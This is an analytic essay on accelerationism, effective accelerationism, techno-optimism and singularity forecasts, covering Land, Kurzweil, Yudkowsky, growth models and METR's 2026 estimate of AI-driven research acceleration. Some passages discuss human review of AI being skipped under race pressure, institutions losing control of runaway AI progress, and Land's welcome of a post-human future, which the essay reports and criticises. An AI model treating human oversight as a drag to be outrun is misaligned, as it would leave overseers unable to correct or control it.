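# Accelerationism, techno-optimism and the singularity: fast technology and slow human timescales

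## What accelerationism, techno-optimism and the singularity mean

Accelerationism is the view that people should speed up technological or economic change instead of restraining it. In current debate that change is nearly always the development of artificial intelligence, and an accelerationist wants AI to advance as fast as possible. Techno-optimism is the broader and milder view that technology is the main source of human betterment and that more of it will on balance do good. A techno-optimist can still favour safety tests and waiting periods. The singularity is a supposed future point at which machine intelligence improves so fast that people can no longer follow or predict events. People usually imagine it happening through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. The end result would be superintelligence,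 meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

Many people hold all three views, so the terms are easily confused. But a person can expect a singularity and dread it, or love technology and still want some of it delayed.

### Where the word comes from

"Accelerationism" appears in Roger Zelazny's science-fiction novel *Lord of Light* (1967). A small elite rules a colonised planet as gods by keeping advanced machines to itself, and dissenters called Accelerationists want to share the machines with everyone.

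The political sense comes from a critic, the British theorist Benjamin Noys. He first read the philosopher Nick Land in the early 1990s and labelled the work "Deleuzian Thatcherism", a jibe at its mixture of French theory and free-market politics. When Land's ideas came back into circulation in the 2000s, Noys wanted a more exact label and chose "accelerationism". He had read Zelazny's novel but did not knowingly borrow from it, and Noys (2014), in *Malign Velocities*, attributes the coincidence to the unconscious. The coinage is usually dated to 2010, when he published *The Persistence of the Negative*, and the University of Chichester's *Accelerated Times?* gives the same date. That is probably a little late, because Monoskop, an online archive of art and theory, lists a blog post by Noys titled "Accelerationism" from October 2008.

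Noys was criticising a strategy from French theory of the 1970s. In 1972, Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari asked whether revolutionaries should withdraw from the world market or go further into it, and they leaned towards going further. The reasoning is that if capitalism dissolves every settled order, pushing it harder may dissolve capitalism too. Noys thought this defeatist. *A Marxist heresy?*, an essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, describes how some writers on the left nevertheless adopted his critical term as a name for their own position.

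### The branches

Lê points out in *The no-human future* (2026) that Land did not at first use the word "accelerationism". Land taught at the University of Warwick, where he and Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit in 1995. He regards capitalism as a runaway process in which trade and industry keep intensifying each other with no goal outside the process. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), he calls mankind its "temporary host, not its master", but he wants the process to continue anyway.

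Left accelerationists want technological progress without capitalism. Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek set out the programme in their *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013), arguing that capitalism has begun to hold technology back. They say firms fight over patents, and research that could do more ends up in "marginally better consumer gadgetry". Keynes forecast in 1930 that people would work three hours a day, but Williams and Srnicek argue that work has instead spread into the rest of life. They criticise the left's usual answers, such as local self-sufficiency and direct action, as "folk politics". They would take over the existing systems of production, finance and logistics and use them for common ends, with a good deal of economic planning. Their model is Project Cybersyn, Chile's unsuccessful experiment in running an economy with the help of computers. They deny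 being techno-utopians, since they think a better society requires political action as well as technology.

In the manifesto, Williams and Srnicek distinguish speed from acceleration, a distinction that is useful well outside Marxist theory. A society gains mere speed when it moves faster along a fixed track, with quicker trades and more frequent product launches, while its basic rules stay the same. Acceleration, as they use the word, includes the ability to choose a direction. They accuse Land of confusing the two.

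Land answers that left accelerationism cannot exist. He holds that anything that reliably feeds acceleration is capital by its very nature, so the attempt to separate technology from capitalism is "wholly artificial". This makes his claim true by definition, and no evidence could count against it. If a planned economy outpaced every market economy, Land could classify it as capital. His view of the movement's prospects is better supported. By 2017 he saw left accelerationism sliding back into ordinary socialism, and Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, finds that what survives of it "now takes more sober and restrained forms".

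Most people now use "accelerationism" to mean effective accelerationism, or e/acc. It began among pseudonymous Twitter users. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, quotes the May 2022 tweet in which one of them, "Beff Jezos", announced it. Its supporters want unrestricted technological progress, especially in AI, and trust market competition to deliver it. The founders also offer a justification from physics. Noys defines accelerationism as a movement that embraces technology "to punch through to a postcapitalist future". Read strictly, that definition excludes e/acc, whose supporters don't want to move beyond capitalism. Noys still counts it as right accelerationism, which seems sensible given how much it borrows from Land.

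The violent far right uses "accelerationism" to mean something else. In *An Introduction to Militant Accelerationism* (2022), Kriner defines militant accelerationism as a set of tactics that aggravate social divisions, often through violence, to hasten the collapse of society. Most of its adherents are neofascists or white supremacists. The man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 used the word in a section title of his manifesto. The double meaning causes confusion. Prominent technology investors had already adopted the e/acc label for themselves by August 2024, when an interviewer asked the head of Australia's security agency what an accelerationist was. He described neo-Nazis who want the present order to fall.

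Writers disagree about whether the two are connected. Beauchamp (2019) writes in *Accelerationism*, an article for the news site Vox, that Land's kind of philosophy "morphed into a justification for murder". Whitaker, in *Acceleration How?*, flatly denies a connection. Kriner, Barbarossa and colleagues (2024) take a middle position in *Behind the Skull Mask*, arguing that the philosophy is not inherently violent but that some violent extremists merged their own beliefs with it from the mid-2000s. The tactic is older than the word. Lê gives the example of the Order, an American group that tried to start a race war in the 1980s, decades before Noys coined the term. The two are therefore related in vocabulary but largely unrelated in their aims, because someone who wants AI built faster needs the working power grids, factories and markets that a general collapse would destroy.

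### Three claims inside one position

People who want AI developed as fast as possible usually rely on three separate claims. The first is a forecast that technology will keep speeding up. The second is a value judgment that faster is better. The third, about feasibility, is that restraint is either impossible or harmful.

The forecast, the value claim and the feasibility claim need different evidence. Trends in computing and AI performance can support or undermine the forecast, but they can't show that faster progress would be good. The feasibility claim depends on politics, including whether governments can enforce a limit, whether rivals would respect it, and what would be lost by imposing it. Many people who fear AI accept the forecast but reject the value claim. It is also common to think that the race is dangerous but that nobody can stop it, which means accepting the feasibility claim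 and rejecting the value claim. More unusually, Williams and Srnicek think faster technology would be good but deny that it is on its way, at least while capitalism lasts.

People who make the value claim disagree about who benefits. Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist who wrote *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), argues that the machinery of technology and capital "may be the most pro-human thing there is". Yet he also lists Land among his "patron saints", according to The Spectator's *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*, and Land does not promise that humans will benefit. The founders of e/acc are closer to Land on this point than their admirers in business may realise. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), they profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and expect intelligence to move into non-biological forms. Evidence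 that fast AI would hurt people is therefore a serious problem for Andreessen's argument, but it does not refute someone who never claimed that people would benefit.

The two halves of the feasibility claim are also in tension. If restraint were strictly impossible, campaigning against it would be pointless, so people who lobby against AI regulation must believe that it could at least slow things down. The e/acc founders write in their notes that accurate control of a complex and chaotic society is "practically impossible" and that over-regulation "slows down progress". These statements are compatible if a government can delay a technology without being able to guide it to a chosen result. But then the e/acc position is that restraint does harm, and its supporters have to defend it by weighing harms rather than by appealing to inevitability. Land comes closer to claiming that restraint is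 impossible, writing of attempts by society to respond that "Doing anything, at this point, would take too long."

### Three speeds

"Fast" also needs defining, because it can refer to at least three speeds. The first is the progress of the frontier, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time and the companies that build them. The second is diffusion, the spread of a technology into use by people, firms and governments. The third is adaptation, the rate at which people and institutions adjust their laws, training and habits to the technology that has spread.

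Suppose a new model reads chest scans better than specialists. The frontier moves the day the model works. Hospitals then have to buy it, connect it to their records and persuade staff to rely on it, so several years may pass before it reads most patients' scans. Meanwhile, courts must settle who pays when the model misses a tumour, medical schools must decide what radiologists still need to learn, and a fifty-year-old radiologist must decide whether to retrain. Test scores measure progress at the frontier. Diffusion is better measured by the share of hospitals that use the model, and adaptation by the years it takes to pass a statute or complete a medical degree.

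Much of the argument about whether AI is moving fast comes from mixing these up. One side points to test results and the other to offices that look much as they did, and both can be right. Complaints about the pace of modern life are confused in the same way. Noys begins *Malign Velocities* with the sociologist Hartmut Rosa, who argues that social acceleration has become "totalitarian", a constant demand to work, produce and consume more. Replying that science is too slow does not answer Rosa, because he is writing about the pressure that speed puts on people. Williams and Srnicek make both complaints in one paragraph, saying that people under capitalism get more stress but no very impressive technology.

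Land's best argument is that people tend to treat the time available for a decision as constant when it is shrinking. If a legislature needs three years to write a rule and a new generation of models arrives every two years, the technology has moved one and a half generations by the time the rule takes effect. If a generation lasts six months, it has moved six. The rule is then four times as far out of date, even though the legislature has not slowed down. This is asymmetric acceleration, in which some processes speed up and the unchanged ones become relatively slower, and it can happen even if every advance is welcome.

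Land concludes that deliberation is finished, but this does not follow from the arithmetic. People could reduce the number of generations by writing rules faster or by slowing the arrival of new models.

### Hard cases

Four well-known people serve as a test of the definitions because they are all enthusiastic about technology in some sense but disagree about what to do. The table also includes the founders of e/acc and the left accelerationists for comparison.

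| | Forecast: technology will keep speeding up | Value: faster is better | Feasibility: restraint is impossible or harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders of e/acc | Yes | Yes, and not only for humans | Harmful, more than impossible |
| Williams and Srnicek | Not under capitalism | Yes, in a chosen direction | No, they want planning |
| Ray Kurzweil | Yes | Yes | Mostly, with room for narrow limits |
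| Nick Land | Yes | Yes, with no promise to humans | Yes, it is already too late |
| Vitalik Buterin | Yes | For some technologies | In part |
| Dario Amodei | Yes | Great benefits, but not at maximum speed | No |

Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, predicts a singularity and looks forward to it. That makes him a techno-optimist, but it is less clear whether he is an accelerationist. He sees accelerating technological change as a long-run pattern in history, and if he is right, it needs little advocacy. He has opposed broad bans on technology but accepted narrow restrictions on especially dangerous uses.

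Land is an accelerationist by any definition, since he wants the process to continue and intensify, but he is not a techno-optimist, because he does not hope it will make human life better.

Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes speeding up defensive and decentralising technologies first, an approach he calls d/acc. This position does not fit on a single scale from fast to slow, because it depends on the technology. Someone can be an accelerationist about vaccines and cautious about the largest AI models, so they could not give a good answer to "are you for or against acceleration?" without knowing which technology is meant.

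Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to bring enormous gains, particularly in medicine, and also asks for slower progress. These positions are compatible because techno-optimism doesn't imply maximum speed, though critics sometimes see a contradiction. He wants to pace the frontier, which means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable models improve without stopping development. Hospitals could still adopt existing models as quickly as they can manage. An accelerationist will reply that the cures may depend on models nobody has built yet, in which case a slower frontier would delay them. Two techno-optimists can therefore disagree about pacing because they disagree about how much of the benefit existing models can deliver.

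## Why some people expect a singularity

People were forecasting runaway technological change before anyone had built an electronic computer. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the American historian Henry Adams saw that coal output kept doubling and in 1904 proposed a "Law of Acceleration". He later extended it to human thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In the 1950s the physicist Stan Ulam recorded a conversation in which the mathematician John von Neumann, also extrapolating a trend, spoke of an approaching "essential singularity" in human history.

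### Good and Vinge

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and Good concluded that this process would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. He also wanted this to happen soon, writing that "the survival of man" depended on building such a machine early.

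Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. His premises imply that each machine can improve on the last one, but they leave open by how much and how quickly. Suppose the first redesign makes a machine 10% better, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. The machines would keep improving forever but never become more than about 21% better than the original. For an explosion, the gains have to hold up from round to round. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century, but no one did.

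Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made "the Singularity" the usual name for the idea. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He based this mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Because AI enthusiasts had been promising the same thing for the previous thirty years, he gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty-year period ended in 2023, and about four years remain until the 2030 date.

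Vinge also described how the singularity might fail to happen. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the computers of 1992 might have had ten orders of magnitude less computing power than a human brain. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. People would have some very powerful hardware, but no runaway. This scenario hasn't happened so far. AI companies now get a large share of their engineering from their own models, which is nearly the opposite of what he described.

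### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Good and Vinge both expect runaway progress only once there is a machine smarter than people. Ray Kurzweil's argument doesn't depend on such a machine, because he thinks acceleration is a general law. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that people picture progress as a straight line when it is exponential. He estimates that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

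Kurzweil expects a singularity even though he agrees that every technology eventually levels off. As Fisher and Severini explain, he thinks that each technology follows an S-curve, with slow growth, then fast growth, then a plateau, and that a new technology takes over as the old one flattens. This "cascade of S-curves", each steeper than the last, traces an exponential. He extends the pattern back to the Big Bang and forward to a singularity in the mid-2040s.

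This is a reasonable answer to someone who claims that progress is over because a single technology, such as the silicon chip, is ageing. It is less convincing as a law, because it requires a successor every time, and past successions don't guarantee the next one. The figure of 20,000 years also depends on comparing a year of progress in 1900 with a year in 2000. Calculations per second are easy to count, but it isn't clear what to count for that comparison. Critics also accuse Kurzweil of arguing religiously, since he describes the singularity as humanity's "destiny".

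### Intervals that halve

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known people warning about AI, put the runaway into its simplest form in 1996. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, a later version of his essay, asks what happens if computing speeds double every two years and "computer-based AIs" are doing the research. The lines that Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quotes from it give the answer. Speed doubles every two years of *work*, and a machine that thinks twice as fast gets through two years of work in one calendar year. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months:

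$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = \frac{2}{1-\tfrac{1}{2}} = 4 \text{ years}$$

If the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. No physical machine could do this, but the sum shows how a steady trend becomes runaway growth once the machines being improved are also the researchers.

Now suppose people must spend three months reviewing each new generation before it starts work, and that they can't review any faster however clever the machines become. The three-month figure is made up for illustration.

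| Doubling | Machines alone | With a three-month human review |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 24 months | 27 months |
| 2nd | 12 months | 15 months |
| 3rd | 6 months | 9 months |
| 4th | 3 months | 6 months |
| 10th | about 1.4 days | just over 3 months |
| Total for ten | just under 48 months | 78 months |

After $n$ doublings the total time is $48(1-2^{-n}) + 3n$ months. The machines' share stays below 48 months, but the human share grows by three months with each doubling, so the total grows without limit and there is no longer a singularity. The pace of progress approaches one doubling every three months.

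Four doublings a year is still a sixteenfold increase, and after about nine years machines would be a million times faster than at the start. One slow human step therefore keeps the speed from becoming infinite, but it doesn't keep the pace comfortable for humans. Review takes up 11% of the first round and 98% of the tenth, so a company in a race has much more reason to skip it in later rounds. The company could also start training the next generation during the review, and the three months would then no longer limit the pace.

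Leitl (1996) immediately objected to Yudkowsky's premise on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for futurists. He argued that computing was already "in the saturation zone" and that memory bandwidth was hardly rising, but computers kept improving for decades. A better objection, which Yudkowsky himself came to take seriously, is that faster thinking may not speed up research proportionately. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he imagines that engineers at the chip-maker Intel could only use computers from 1998. He thinks it would be "way off base" to expect their progress to fall all the way back to its 1998 level. Computers are one of several inputs to chip design, so a change in their speed has a less than proportional effect on progress.

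### When growth runs away

One equation covers all these cases. Let $I$ stand for how good machines are at AI research, $k$ for a constant, and $e$ for the strength of the feedback:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = kI^{1+e}$$

If $e = 0$, the machines improve by the same percentage every year, which is ordinary exponential growth and never reaches infinity. If $e$ is above 0, the percentage itself rises as the machines improve, and the solution is

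$$I(t) = \left(I_0^{-e} - ekt\right)^{-1/e}$$

where $I_0$ is the starting level. This reaches infinity at the finite time $t = 1/(ekI_0^{\,e})$. Each doubling takes $2^{-e}$ times as long as the one before, so Yudkowsky's halving intervals correspond to $e = 1$. With $e = 0.1$ each doubling is only about 7% quicker than the last. If the first takes two years, infinity arrives after about 30 years instead of four. If $e$ is below 0, every doubling takes longer than the one before.

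In the mathematical appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil notes that stronger feedback brings the singularity closer, but he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine given finite matter and energy. He prefers a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, so his own singularity is not a point at which knowledge becomes infinite. Double exponential growth is faster than growth with $e = 0$ and eventually slower than growth with any fixed $e > 0$.

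So a great deal depends on the sign of $e$, and diminishing returns push it down. Researchers find the easy ideas first, which makes the remaining ones harder to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work this out for algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given standard. The quantity they care about is an elasticity, the percentage rise in the rate of discovery when efficiency rises by 1%. It corresponds to $1 + e$, and it has two parts:

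$$1 + e = \text{(effect of past discoveries)} + \text{(effect of AI doing research)}$$

In industries from farming to semiconductors, economists estimate the effect of past discoveries at well below 1. On its own, that effect makes $e$ negative, so steady progress requires more and more researchers. AI adds the other contribution to $e$, because better algorithms make better models, which find more algorithms. If past discoveries contributed 0.4, for example, AI would have to contribute more than 0.6 for progress to accelerate without extra people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. They point out that even fully automated research might not lead to Good's explosion if returns diminish fast enough or some other input runs short.

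$e$ can also change. If AI is good at speeding up one part of training and bad at another, progress speeds up until the other part accounts for most of the cost, then slows. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, code that already runs at 50% of a chip's maximum efficiency can only become twice as efficient.

Chess ratings are weaker evidence of diminishing returns than they seem. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy plots the Elo ratings of chess programs over more than thirty years. Computing power and algorithms improved exponentially, but the ratings rose in nearly a straight line. Elo is a logarithmic scale, however. Every 100 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by the same factor, so a straight line in Elo means exponential growth in the odds. Arguments about whether AI shows diminishing returns often depend on the choice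 of scale in this way. A safer measure is how much faster research goes, because that is what feeds back into further progress.

### Evidence from inside the companies

The best evidence on that question comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

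The measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate of 1.9 times the old rate of improvement, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Estimates from other ways of analysing the data range from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in the next year.

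Outsiders can't check more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, saying that it could help competitors. METR took no payment and was free to publish its main conclusions, which is some reassurance, but readers still have to trust METR on the 80% figure.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the pace of AI progress requires a much larger speed-up in research labour. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power, so doubling it through algorithms alone means finding algorithmic improvements two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to run experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Easy ideas then run out sooner, which raises the requirement to around ten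 times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times, which is consistent with this figure.

Cotra finds this alarming and thinks a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the same arithmetic also gives sceptics some support. If researchers have to work ten times faster to make progress twice as fast, the other inputs are already slowing progress considerably, much as the review does in the table above.

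Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the feedback directly, two months before METR reported. On their model, acceleration sustains itself if each extra point on the Epoch index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers had reported working about four times faster with Claude, when models scored about 16 points higher than those of early 2025. This works out at 9% a point, below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But they also expect the return per point to be rising. If the speed-up has really gone from fourfold to twelvefold, the return on the latest points would exceed the threshold if the models gained fewer than about seven points in the meantime. That calculation relies entirely on self-reports, which deserve suspicion. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AI made experienced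 programmers slower.

Other evidence supports METR's estimate but doesn't settle the sign of $e$. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, reports that the length of software task AI can complete half the time has doubled every three or four months since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the whole period since 2019. A positive $e$ would shorten doubling times, but so would increased spending, and AI companies have been adding chips and staff the whole time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn that the abilities that matter most for AI research are getting harder to measure.

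### Forecasts in late 2026

In 2025, the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, two of its members, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, barely changed their forecasts.

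Five days after METR's report came out, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. They mean AI so good that a company would rather have it with no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers with no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. From METR's figures, they calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of reaching that speedup by November at under 4%.

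The forecasters' model had given a 4% chance to something that then happened, so they rightly changed the model. They also tried simpler extrapolations, most of which give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. But these methods are less independent than they look. METR's report was the biggest single influence, one of the other extrapolations uses Anthropic's own chart of how much research it has automated, and another uses self-reported speed-ups. If Anthropic is unusual, or if its index overrates recent models, several of the estimates will be wrong at once.

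In late November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted a debate between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects a longer wait. Kokotajlo put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 above 50%, and Erdil put it at about 20% (Patel, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he still considers such an explosion a real possibility within about two years. Patel himself expects superintelligence by 2030 (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026).

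Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who foresaw the fall in the price of solar power, argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that no explosion is imminent. He wrote in September, before METR's assessment, which is the strongest evidence against him. The economics writer Noah Smith, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), thinks that debates about AI safety have focused on the wrong event. The worked example gives him some support, because progress that doubles every three months would give a legislature most of the same problems as an explosion, even though it never becomes one.

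Williams gives the best general reason for doubt, that events this large and sudden almost never happen. But he also thinks the believers have had the stronger case about capabilities. In a 2022 tournament, people with proven forecasting records gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. By November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The record so far therefore strongly favors people who expect rapid improvement on well-defined tasks. The explosion is a further claim. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could accelerate at easily checked work such as coding and mathematics without accelerating at everything else. No explosion has ever happened, so nobody has a record of forecasting them.

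### Merging with machines

Kurzweil's answer to the three-month review is that the reviewers will speed up too. He expects biological and machine intelligence to merge, and he describes the singularity as that merger. Vinge thought something similar was possible, which he called intelligence amplification. He expected it to be much easier than building a mind from nothing, since in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". His suggestions were mostly modest, such as teams of people and computers playing chess together.

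Merging with machines would let people keep up only if it happened soon enough. Kurzweil expects it in the mid-2040s, but the AI Futures Project expects machines to outdo the best human researchers in 2027. If both are right, people will spend most of two decades at their present speed beside much faster machines. Implants also require surgery and clinical trials, and human biology limits how fast those can go.

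Even a successful implant might not remove the slow step. If a fast machine component does most of someone's thinking but their biological brain still has to understand and approve the result, that step takes as long as it ever did. If the brain doesn't have to approve, the decision is fast, but it is less clear that the person made it. Kurzweil can reply that a self is an enduring pattern and not the material that carries it, so a pattern running mostly on a machine would still be the same person. Someone who rejects that view of identity will conclude that the merger replaces the slow human instead of speeding them up.

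Kurzweil's answer also works only if nearly everyone merges with machines. Some people will not want to, and a parliament or a jury can't move much faster than its members who have not merged.

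## The argument from capital and physics: Nick Land and effective accelerationism

Kurzweil treats acceleration as a regularity in history, which a person could welcome or regret. Nick Land and the founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc) make the stronger claim that acceleration follows from the nature of capitalism or from the laws of thermodynamics, so anyone who resists it has misunderstood the world. Land reached this view through French philosophy and the e/acc founders through physics, but their theories overlap. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who posts as Beff Jezos, described himself as "Landian" because he believes that capitalism literally is an artificial intelligence algorithm. He was speaking to the physicist Stephen Hsu in *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism* (2026), an episode of Hsu's podcast Manifold.

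### Going further into the market

The question of whether to leave the world market or go further into it comes from a few much-quoted lines in Deleuze and Guattari's *Anti-Oedipus* (1972). They were replying to the economist Samir Amin, who advised poor countries to leave. The opposite course would be "To go still further, that is, in the movement of the market", and so to "accelerate the process", a phrase they credit to Nietzsche. They use the word deterritorialisation for the way the market pulls people and things loose from the places, customs and ranks that held them. For example, a field that one family has always farmed becomes an asset with a price, and the family's children leave for a factory town. As Noys explains, they thought that capitalism also ties the desires it has loosened back to the family. They suggest that the loosening has perhaps not yet gone far enough to break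 capitalism.

The passage is tentative, a string of questions with a "perhaps" in the middle, and Noys grants that the book contains other strategies. Land reads the passage as a recommendation. He pairs it with an 1848 speech in which Marx said he would vote for free trade because it was destructive and would hasten the revolution. Marx, like Deleuze and Guattari, expected something better to follow capitalism, but Land drops that expectation. He sees no difference between intensifying capitalism and destroying it, because capitalism already consists of destroying its own older forms.

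### Capital as a feedback loop

Land explains this with cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. A thermostat works by negative feedback, turning the heating down when the room gets too warm so that the temperature stays near one value. A microphone too close to its loudspeaker creates positive feedback, with each sound coming back louder until the speaker howls. Land thinks modern history is a positive feedback loop. Profits from trade pay for machines, the machines make cheaper goods, cheaper goods widen the market, and the wider market pays for more machines. In the newest round, the machines produce intelligence itself. Land writes in *Meltdown* (1994) that "as markets learn to manufacture intelligence", politics "tries to get a grip". Epoch Magazine describes the end point as a capitalism that seems to run as an autonomous, inhuman circuit.

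But as with Good's self-improving machines, such a loop grows without limit only if the gains hold up from round to round. If each $100 of new trade leads to only $50 of further trade, then $25, and so on, the total never passes $200. If each $100 leads to $110 instead, new trade grows by 10% every round without end.

Land's argument requires the ratio of each round to the last to stay above 1, and to keep rising if growth is to keep speeding up in percentage terms. He doesn't measure this ratio. World output grew by about 5% a year in the 1960s and has grown by about 3% a year in recent decades, so the feedback loop has continued, but percentage growth has not sped up. AI might change that, for the reasons METR and others give. But then the evidence for acceleration would come from AI research, and Land's claim about the essence of capital would add little to it.

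Land also argues that acceleration outruns the institutions that could restrain it. Courts, legislatures and central banks supply negative feedback, but they need time to think. Suppose that each generation of models is twice as capable as the last, and that a legislature takes three years to write a rule. By the time it finishes, models are 2.8 times as capable if a generation lasts two years, and 64 times as capable if it lasts six months. The correction comes too late to do much, so the loop speeds up and the next correction comes even later. Land therefore describes acceleration as a "brake failure". He calls the problem "transcendental", a term from Kant, because people need time to think about anything, including how little time they have.

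This is the most original part of his theory, and it identifies a real weakness in institutions that react to events. But people can set limits in advance. American stock exchanges halt trading automatically when the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day. Regulators could take months to debate that rule, yet it takes effect within seconds of the fall. Deciding in advance is harder because people have to guess what will go wrong, and they sometimes guess badly. Land would have to show that deciding in advance cannot work at all before he could conclude that control is over.

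### A countdown to 2012

*Meltdown* also contains something close to a forecast. Land lists ten dates as "compression thresholds", with no events attached: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. The gaps between them are 256, 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 years. This is the halving series that Yudkowsky used two years later for computing speeds, and it has a finite sum:

$$1500 + 256 + 128 + 64 + \dots = 1500 + 512 = 2012$$

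So infinitely many thresholds should have occurred before the end of 2012. Land calls the curve "logistic", though that word usually means an S-curve that levels off. His series leaves no intervals after 2012, but fourteen more years have gone by at the ordinary rate. An admirer could still point out that in 2012 a neural network won an important image-recognition contest and set off the present boom in AI. It may be unfair to judge *Meltdown* as a forecast, because much of it is written as science fiction, but the dates show how the theory works. Land chose a curve that ends in a singularity and applied it to history, and he gives no reason to prefer it to one that does not.

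### Why Land welcomes the end of humanity

In *Meltdown*, Land calls man "a problem, drag" for capital to overcome, and writes that "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." In the 2017 essay he calls capital "inherently nihilistic". Someone who believed all this could easily be horrified, and it isn't obvious why Land isn't.

Vincent Lê tries to answer that kind of question at length in *Unknown Lands* (2025). Hurst (2026), in *Land Down Under*, calls it the first book-length appraisal of Land's ideas and reports that Lê wrote most of it in 2017 and 2018. Lê summarises his reading in *The no-human future*. He argues that Land's one motive throughout has been to attack human narcissism, the habit of treating reality as if it revolved around people. Around 1988 Land thought a revolt against capitalism would do this best. By 1993 he had decided that capitalism would do it better, because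 a machine far more intelligent than people would show how limited human thought had always been. On this reading, Land could move from the revolutionary left to the reactionary right without giving up his original project.

This also explains Land's enthusiasm for a future without humans. Mind Matters' *Future?* (2026) quotes passages in which Lê writes that Land finds this future joyous and is committed to an "absolute – if inhuman – knowing of the real". People can contribute to that knowledge only by not obstructing it.

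Lê's reading makes Land more consistent, but it also shows that he does have a value, since he prefers knowledge free of human bias to the continued existence of humans. Hurst quotes Land's early book on the French writer Georges Bataille, which says that the one criterion of taste in philosophy is to avoid "the vulgarity of anthropomorphism". Taste is an odd basis for welcoming extinction, because someone who doesn't share it has no reason to step aside. The wish to avoid anthropomorphism is also itself a human taste. Lê presents Land as confronting people with their mortality and with the claim that none of their values will truly survive. This argument is weak. Values do outlive the people who hold them, since parents teach children and strangers read books. Extinction would end that, which is a reason to think it much worse than an ordinary death.

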